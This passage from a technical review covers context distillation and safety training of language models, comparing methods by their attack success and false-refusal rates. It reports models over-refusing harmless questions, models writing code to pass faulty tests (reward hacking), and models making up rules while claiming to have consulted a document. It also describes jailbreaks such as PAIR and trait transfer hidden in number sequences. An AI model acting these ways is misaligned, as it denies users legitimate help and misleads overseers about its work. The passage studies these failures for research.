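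Yuan and colleagues blame training that focuses on whether to refuse a request instead of on what a safe answer can contain. Their replacement, safe completion, keeps the distillation step but changes the teacher's instruction. Previously the teacher could only comply or refuse. Now it can also give general guidance without operational detail, and when it refuses, it should briefly explain why and offer constructive alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The main test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, not whether the request looks like a request for criminal advice.

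The reinforcement learning stage multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ measures how well the answer follows the policy and $h$ how helpful it is. An answer can earn a high $h$ by pointing the user to a good alternative.

This reward avoids the main flaw in Llama 2's selection rule, which considered only safety. In Meta's published scores, the warning about sex in a pan had the highest safety score of the six answers (0.92), but its product is only 0.06, the lowest of the six. In the comedy roast example, the product is 0.35 for the refusal and 0.03 for the insults, so the reward doesn't favor a helpful but unsafe answer either.

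To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completion, and graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on the others. Among answers graded safe, those from the safe-completion model were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

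Part of that last gain follows from the scoring scale, which gives 1 point for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice and 3 for a concrete alternative. Yuan and colleagues also changed the teacher's instruction and the reward at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new distillation step.

### Guidelines for how to reason

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, distil instructions for thinking a request through rather than a list of forbidden subjects. To investigate why ordinary refusal training fails against unfamiliar jailbreaks, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on refusals and helpful answers from GPT-4o. Even with only 800 refusals, the model resisted plain harmful requests, but it did poorly against four kinds of disguised request, including ones rephrased in the past tense and ones backed by persuasive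 arguments.

The researchers then sampled up to 128 answers to each request and counted an attack as failed if any answer was safe. By this measure, the success of the disguised attacks fell by an average of 60%. Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the model already had enough safety knowledge but didn't use it consistently.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the measure is very lenient. A model that answers safely only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one safe answer in 128 attempts ($1 - 0.98^{128}$). Although the result doesn't show that the model recognises the disguises, it shows that the model can produce safe answers to these requests, which is what context distillation needs.

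The model's internal representations of plain harmful requests were clearly separate from those of harmless requests, but those of disguised harmful ones overlapped with the harmless group. Wang, Qin and colleagues suggest that a bare "I'm sorry" is so easy to learn that the model learns to associate it with superficial features of the request.

Their remedy is to put guidelines before each harmful prompt and have a language model reason at length. The guidelines cover the number of steps and lines of reasoning to try, the user's intent and role, and social and cultural values. The model regularly reflects on its reasoning and scores the current step's safety from 0 to 1. In early trials, it sometimes failed to refuse despite its own scores, so the researchers added an instruction to end with a refusal based on them. They kept only responses that followed the guidelines and refused, then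 removed the guidelines from these examples and trained the student on what remained.

The trained models resisted unfamiliar attacks significantly better than models with plain refusal training. However, the guided examples come from harmful prompts and all end in refusal, even though the guidelines have the model consider what the user intends. A student model could therefore learn that reasoning about safety always leads to refusal.

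### How the instruction's wording affects the reasoning

The stricter instruction that Zhang, Loye and colleagues gave to DeepSeek-R1 shows how particular phrases can prevent particular faults in the reasoning. They had found three broad faults in its uninstructed answers:

- The reasoning never recognises the harm.
- The reasoning recognises the harm but overthinks, for example by wavering over whether to comply or by including dangerous details.
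- The reasoning concludes that the model should refuse, but the answer complies.

The RealSafe instruction dealt only with the first fault. To curb overthinking, the stricter version requires an immediate refusal. It also tells the model to leave harmful information out of its reasoning. The answer must begin with "Sorry" whenever the reasoning calls for a refusal, so that the two stay consistent. If the model finds no clear risk, it should answer normally.

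The difference was clearest against PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises a jailbreak based on the target's replies. PAIR's average success rate across the four students was 63% when the training answers were generated without an instruction, 26% with the RealSafe instruction, and 13% with the stricter one.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning needs to be long. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers with brief reasoning and another in which it checked each request against eight fixed categories of harm. The table shows averages over the same four students and three attacks as the earlier comparison.

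| Training answers | Attack success | False refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RealSafe instruction | 11.5% | 5.5% | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter instruction | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o, eight categories | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1 |

The checklist, in effect a short policy, produced the lowest attack success rate and the most false refusals. Long reasoning was evidently unnecessary for refusing these requests, which were all versions of 50 plainly harmful questions. It should matter more for borderline requests, where a model has to work out whether a rule applies, but the experiment provides little evidence about those. Its only test of harmless requests was XSTest, and each training set included 100 other XSTest prompts, so the false-refusal rates are probably lower than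 they would be on unfamiliar questions.

### Reasoning borrowed from another model

OpenAI's student starts as a copy of its teacher, but researchers who work with small open models usually train them on reasoning from a different model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, combined seven teachers with six students. Larger teachers wrote safer training answers but didn't consistently produce safer students. Students lost more of their general abilities when the teacher was small. Qwen2.5 14B's scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57% when it trained on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

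*Beyond SFT* (2025) also found that data distilled from DeepSeek models did little to improve the safety of structurally different models, such as IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny.

Pathmanathan and Huang's student models were also inconsistent. For many of the harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer on one attempt, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. Unsafe answers often still contained the kind of reasoning the student had learned. On these answers, the student's next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than on safe answers, and the researchers infer that the unsafe behaviour is left over from that model.

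A less specific explanation is that fine-tuning tends to change a model most on text that resembles the training data, which here consisted of safety reasoning and refusals. Other text, including ordinary helpful answers, would then also look closer to the original model. The researchers' remedy is to sample eight answers and choose the one whose internal representation least resembles the original model's. This reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests. It also lowered scores by 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test, a side effect that the less specific explanation would explain.

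### The objection to memorised rules

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) that distilling rules teaches the student a rigid link between reciting a rule and refusing. The supervised loss gives equal weight to the tokens that recite a rule and the tokens that analyze whether it applies. If most examples that recite a rule end in refusal, the student can fit them by reciting the rule and refusing, with little analysis in between.

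They also question whether a model needs to memorise detailed rules. In untrained Qwen3 models, adding one sentence to the system prompt telling them not to answer questions that violate regulations raised the share of safe answers by 12 to 15 percentage points. More detailed prompts improved safety further, but they also led the models to put harmless questions in forbidden categories. If one sentence provides much of the safety gain, and the hard part is recognising harmless questions, then effort spent on memorising more rules is misdirected.

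The alternative keeps the rules outside the weights, in a document with 107 entries in 21 categories. Training teaches the model when to look up the rules and how to apply them. The model first learns from examples in which a much larger Qwen3 model uses the same document, then goes through reinforcement learning. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. For a harmless prompt on a sensitive subject, a refusal earns 0.5 points and a safe, helpful answer earns 1.5. The model loses points for faulty lookups and gets nothing if it makes up a rule.

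During reinforcement learning, the model tended to consult the rules too often. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to whichever choice is rarer among the answers to a prompt. Apart from upper and lower limits, the weight for answer $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{(|G|/N_i)^{\tau}}{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j}(|G|/N_j)^{\tau}},$$

where $|G|$ is the number of answers in the group, $N_i$ is the number that made the same choice as answer $i$ about consulting the rules, and $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. If seven of eight answers consult the rules and $\tau = 1$, each of the seven gets a weight of 0.57 and the eighth gets 4. The two choices then have equal total weight.

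The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Safety is the average share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely across five tests. Another five tests measure false refusal, and the table lists one of them, OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, separately from the other four. The comparison method is STAR-1, whose training data contains reasoning from safety policies.

| Method | Safety | False refusals, all five | OR-Bench | Other four |
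|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9% | 5.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| Rule lookup, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 71.7% | 10.5% |
| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| STAR-1 with more harmless data | 84.7% | 15.2% | 50.3% | 6.5% |
| Rule lookup, supervised stage | 97.2% | 15.0% | 43.8% | 7.8% |
| Rule lookup, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

The final model is safer than either version of STAR-1 and refuses far fewer harmless prompts. But most of the drop in false refusals came from reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage, the lookup model refused 15.0% of harmless prompts, almost the same as the version of STAR-1 with more harmless data. STAR-1 has no reinforcement learning stage, whereas OpenAI's method does. A fairer test of distillation would give a distilled student the same rewards, including the extra point for answering harmless prompts.

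The untrained model with rule lookup also refused more harmless prompts than either STAR-1 student. Rules can therefore cause false refusals even when a model reads them from a document, so memorisation can't be the only cause.

The overall improvement also depends heavily on OR-Bench, and the harmless training prompts came from a larger OR-Bench collection. On the other four tests, the final model's advantage over STAR-1 with more harmless data is only 2.4 points, and it refuses slightly more than the untrained model. The safety scores may also be somewhat inflated because the same classifier supplied the rewards and judged the answers.

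These replies don't fully answer the objection. After the supervised stage alone, the lookup model was 12.5 points safer than STAR-1 with more harmless data, at about the same rate of false refusals. But its teacher and training prompts were also different, so the lookup may not explain all of the gain.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) also warns that rules can make a model too strict, but attributes this to rules written like computer code. It proposes having models reason from worked cases as well as rules. A case can show how a rule applies to an awkward request, so the developer doesn't have to write an exception for it.

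If the rules stay in a document, a developer can revise them without retraining the model. Lookup isn't completely reliable, though. Before training, models sometimes made up rules and presented them as if they had consulted the document. A distilled model can make the same error whenever it recalls a rule, and it has no document to check the rule against.

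## What the model keeps when the prompt is removed

If training has moved a preprompt's whole effect into the weights, putting the preprompt back should change nothing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, call this property context invariance. For a trained student $p_\theta$, it means that

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \approx p_\theta(y \mid c, x),$$

where $c$ is the preprompt, $x$ the user's message and $y$ the answer. The usual training doesn't ensure this. The loss compares the student without the preprompt to the teacher with it, so the student never practises answering with the preprompt in place.

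A student can fail this test in two ways. It may have absorbed only part of the preprompt, in which case putting the preprompt back still helps. Or it may already have the preprompt's effect, in which case putting the preprompt back applies that effect twice, and a safety preprompt adds its caution twice. Suppose, as in the earlier example with refusal scores, that a preprompt adds 2 to every question's score and distillation permanently adds the same 2. A harmless question that sounds dangerous then goes from a 10% chance of refusal to 45% after distillation, and to 86% if the preprompt is put back.

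### Fourteen trials

Wang and colleagues used on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each student with and without the prompt. They measured the damage as

$$\text{Harm} = P(\text{wrong with the prompt} \mid \text{right without it}).$$

Restoring the prompt lowered accuracy in eight of the combinations, changing many right answers to wrong ones. In others it still helped, so the student had absorbed it only partly. In the rest it made little difference.

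Only four of the 14 results concern safety, and only in a narrow sense, because they use Ye and colleagues' content moderation task, which never requires the model to refuse. The other ten cover medical exam questions, two grid games and mathematics. The table shows all four content moderation results and some of the others.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without prompt | Accuracy with prompt | Harm |
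|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% | 77.5% | 4.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 7.4% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 78.2% | 5.5% |
| Medical questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 69.3% | 70.4% | 3.7% |
| Frozen Lake (game) | Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7% | 61.6% | 15.9% |

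The harm rate can overstate the problem because it ignores wrong answers that the prompt corrects. On content moderation, the prompt changed about 28 of Llama 3.1 8B's 498 answers from right to wrong and about 22 from wrong to right, which is close to what random changes would produce. On the medical questions, it changed about 58 of Llama 3.2 3B's 500 answers from right to wrong and only 11 from wrong to right, which is clearly a loss.

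Almost any change to a prompt will also overturn some answers. Qwen3-8B's prompt for the medical questions was "You are a helpful assistant", which contains almost nothing to absorb. Adding it still overturned 3.7% of the right answers, and the rates for content moderation are not far above that. In the games and the mathematics tests, the models sampled their outputs at random, so a second attempt without the prompt would have turned some successes into failures.

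The evidence that restoring the prompt does damage is therefore fairly good for the medical questions and the games, but weak for the one task related to safety. Wang and colleagues also trained each student only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

### Training the student to ignore the prompt

To make students more stable, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

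$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\big).$$

No-Context Anchoring treats the student's behaviour without the prompt as fixed during training, so the penalty only pulls its behaviour with the prompt towards its behaviour without it. The method reuses answers the student has already written and needs one extra pass through the model per training step. It reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average. On content moderation, harm fell to between 2.0% and 4.2%.

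The same divergence limits how much a returning prompt can change any particular behaviour. For refusals, the average change in probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)},$$

where the divergence covers whole answers, not single tokens. If it averages 0.02 nats, putting the preprompt back can change the refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points.

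It is less clear that a developer should want this for a safety preprompt, because anchoring also removes any benefit the prompt still has. In one Frozen Lake combination, the student won 86.5% of games with the prompt after ordinary distillation, but only 70.1% after anchoring. On content moderation, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy with the prompt fell from 77.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues overlook that drop when they call a 2-point loss on medical questions the only notable trade-off in the question-answering tasks. A company that adds a safety prompt to make a chatbot stricter, for instance because children use it, needs the prompt to have an effect.

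### Llama 2's default system prompt

Llama 2 provides a rougher test of context invariance, based on refusals. Meta had distilled safety preprompts into the model, but its released code still put a safety prompt before every conversation by default. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Meta also used this prompt in all the evaluations in the Llama 2 paper. That would include the human safety evaluation, though the Llama 2 paper doesn't make clear whether the prompt was used there.

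Meta removed the default prompt in August 2023, within weeks of the release. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* describes this as trading safety for helpfulness. In a note copied on the Chinese code-sharing site OpenI, Meta cites user feedback and says it wants to reduce false refusals, which can result from "overly broad instructions to be cautious". It kept the prompt as an optional example and advised developers to keep running separate safety classifiers. Röttger and colleagues had reported the false refusals in an early version of their paper.

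The background section gave their overall results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The table breaks down its full refusals on XSTest by type of prompt.

| Prompts | With default prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Safe, all types | 38% | 14% |
| Definitions ("What is LSD?") | 40% | 4% |
| Historical events | 32% | 4% |
| Words with two meanings ("a can of coke") | 28% | 8% |
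| Private details of fictional characters | 44% | 16% |
| Safe settings ("build a weapon in Minecraft") | 96% | 60% |

Llama 2 already had extensive safety training, yet adding its default safety prompt cut the share of harmless questions that it answered fully from 70.4% to 40.4%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of context distillation, because Llama 2 also went through RLHF and the default prompt may not have been among the preprompts that Meta distilled. But it does show that instructing a model to be cautious can still make it more cautious after it has been trained to be.

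The breakdown also helps show where the false refusals came from. Deleting the system prompt nearly eliminated those about definitions and history, so almost all of them came from the prompt. False refusals about video games and other safe settings came mostly from the weights. Each type has only 25 test prompts, so a single refusal is 4%.

Llama 2 fully complied with none of XSTest's unsafe prompts, with or without its default system prompt, so the test is too easy to show whether the system prompt made the model safer. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* uses a harder set of 400 direct requests from categories in which models tend to fail. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave very harmful answers to 11 of them (2.75%) without the safety prompt and to none with it. The prompt also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 20.3% to 6.5%, though part of that drop may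 come from changes in format, because the scoring counts only exact answers. Meta seems to have given up a small amount of safety for a large gain in usefulness.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can learn more from a prompted teacher than anyone can see in its answers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, study an effect that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. The experiment runs as follows:

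1. A system prompt makes the teacher obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, without the system prompt.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student sometimes names cats much more often than before. This is subliminal learning, which uses the same steps as context distillation, except that the training questions are unrelated to the prompt. A filter that checks the meaning of the training text can't catch the trait, because the text is only numbers.

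The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. With LoRA, it was weak when the rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, was too low or too high.

What the student kept also depended on the surrounding prompt. In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the student was given Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. The student's answers mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time, against 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the default prompt for testing, the rate never rose above 13.1%. With no system prompt at either stage, which is closest to ordinary context distillation, it peaked at 19.9%.

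Related traits can gain more than the one in the prompt. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, set favourite colours, animals and cities by system prompt. They had teachers generate numbers, random tokens, chemical elements, mathematics solutions and code. For a teacher with trait $z$, they measured how much the student's probability of giving answer $z'$ rose:

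$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)},$$

where $q$ is a question such as "What's your favorite color?" A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, often a similar one.

This measure detects much smaller effects than counting answers does. A gain of 1 nat raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.27%, which a user would hardly notice. This difference in sensitivity may be why Zhao and Zhong found transfer in Llama 3.1, while Nief and colleagues found none.

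In both studies, the teacher and student started from the same weights, as they do when a model learns from its own prompted answers. A preprompt that asks for responsible answers could therefore also pass on a related trait, such as a habit of moralising, and a developer who tests only for refusals would miss it. But neither study used a safety preprompt, and it isn't known whether the effect would matter compared with the caution visible in the answers. The risk seems higher for methods that use LoRA, such as ThinkSafe, than for those that train all the weights, such as OPSA.

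### Good answers written under a bad prompt

A programming experiment shows more directly that filtering can fail. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) studies a kind of reward hacking in which a model writes code to pass faulty tests instead of solving the problem properly. The researchers had GPT-4o mini answer under a prompt that encouraged this, kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained the model on them without the prompt. The trained model still hacked more than before. The researchers call this procedure re-contextualization and describe it as "a form of context distillation".

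The final answers were honest, but traces of the prompt remained in the reasoning. Half of the training examples mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. The student seems to have learned to think about the tests, which led it to hack on other problems. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o, a different model, so it can't be purely subliminal. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini already hacked often before training. They hacked less afterward, but still more than after the standard training used for comparison.

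A safety preprompt might work similarly. Suppose a developer generates answers to harmless questions under a safety preprompt and discards every refusal. The remaining answers are helpful, but their reasoning may still focus on what could go wrong. A student trained on them could then look for danger in other questions and refuse some of them. The programming experiment didn't test this, or any desirable trait. A developer could test for this effect by training two students on equally helpful answers to the same harmless questions, one set generated with the preprompt and one without, and comparing their false refusals.

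Leaving the prompt in place during training can have the opposite effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of an unwanted trait, under a prompt that asks for it, show less of the trait when the prompt is removed. One explanation is that the prompt already elicits the trait, so training does less to make it a general habit. Context distillation removes the prompt from the student's training examples, so the student has to learn the behaviour as its default.

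The suppression can be incomplete, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that bad behaviour which seemed to have disappeared can return when a prompt contains cues from the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises findings that prompts which seem to ask for the opposite behaviour can also bring it back. These experiments concern harmful traits, but distilled safety could also depend on context. A student trained with an empty system prompt may be less cautious under a company's own system prompt, so developers should test it under the kinds of prompt that companies use.

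### Prompt or weights?

A developer who has written a good safety preprompt can leave it in the prompt, distil it, or do both.

Placing a 1,000-token safety policy before a million conversations a day adds a billion tokens a day. Software can store the processed prompt and reuse it, which saves much of the computation, but the policy still takes up space in the context. Distillation saves much more when the policy is long. ThinkSafe's refusal instruction is only two sentences long, so distilling it saves very little.

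A prompt is easier to revise than distilled instructions, as Meta's quick removal of Llama 2's default prompt shows. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's page for Haiku 4.5 lists a system prompt from October 2025 and an updated one from January 2026. Snell and colleagues showed that a developer can also replace distilled instructions, but this requires another round of training and testing.

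Willison compared Anthropic's published prompts for two other models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found a new instruction not to reproduce song lyrics. Nobody can read a distilled instruction directly from the weights, so outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Prompts aren't always public, though. Willison (2025) described a hidden system prompt in the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers to programmers, and wanted to know exactly what it contained. Some companies prefer to keep their instructions private, which Wang and colleagues mention as a reason to move them into the weights.

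The strongest argument for training safety into the weights is that whoever runs the model can delete a prompt. Mistral let programmers turn its safety prompt on or off with a single setting. On the 400 direct requests in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, a Mistral model gave very harmful answers 50% of the time without a safety prompt and 4.5% of the time with Llama 2's safety prompt. Llama 2, which had much more safety training, gave such answers 2.75% of the time without a safety prompt. Leaving out the prompt by mistake is therefore far more dangerous with the Mistral model.

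Safety in the weights can also erode. The same paper reports what happened when its researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful:

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Very harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% |

Adding the safety prompt after fine-tuning restored most of the lost safety. Including it during fine-tuning as well made the model less safe than never using it, perhaps because the model learned to associate the prompt with simply answering the question. The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning without the prompt and adding it when the model is in use. This is a good reason to keep a prompt as a backup even after distilling it, though on Llama 2 the same prompt also caused many false refusals.

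A small student project at Harvard compared the two approaches more directly. It tested a version of Qwen3-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but with little safety training, under several safety prompts. It compared the results with those of the 8-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1, which was trained on refusals that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under a safety instruction. With the best prompts, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests came within about 5% of RealSafe-R1's, and Qwen wrongly refused roughly half as many questions in a set of difficult but harmless ones.

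RealSafe-R1 refused nearly all of those harmless questions, so it was easy to beat. The project used only 500 test prompts in each of three runs, and just 50 of them were difficult harmless questions. The two models also differ in their base model, since RealSafe-R1 8B is built on Llama and the prompted model is Qwen. The result shows that a good prompt can be better than over-cautious training, but not that prompting is generally better than distillation. A fairer comparison would distil the best of these prompts into the same Qwen model and test it against the prompted original.
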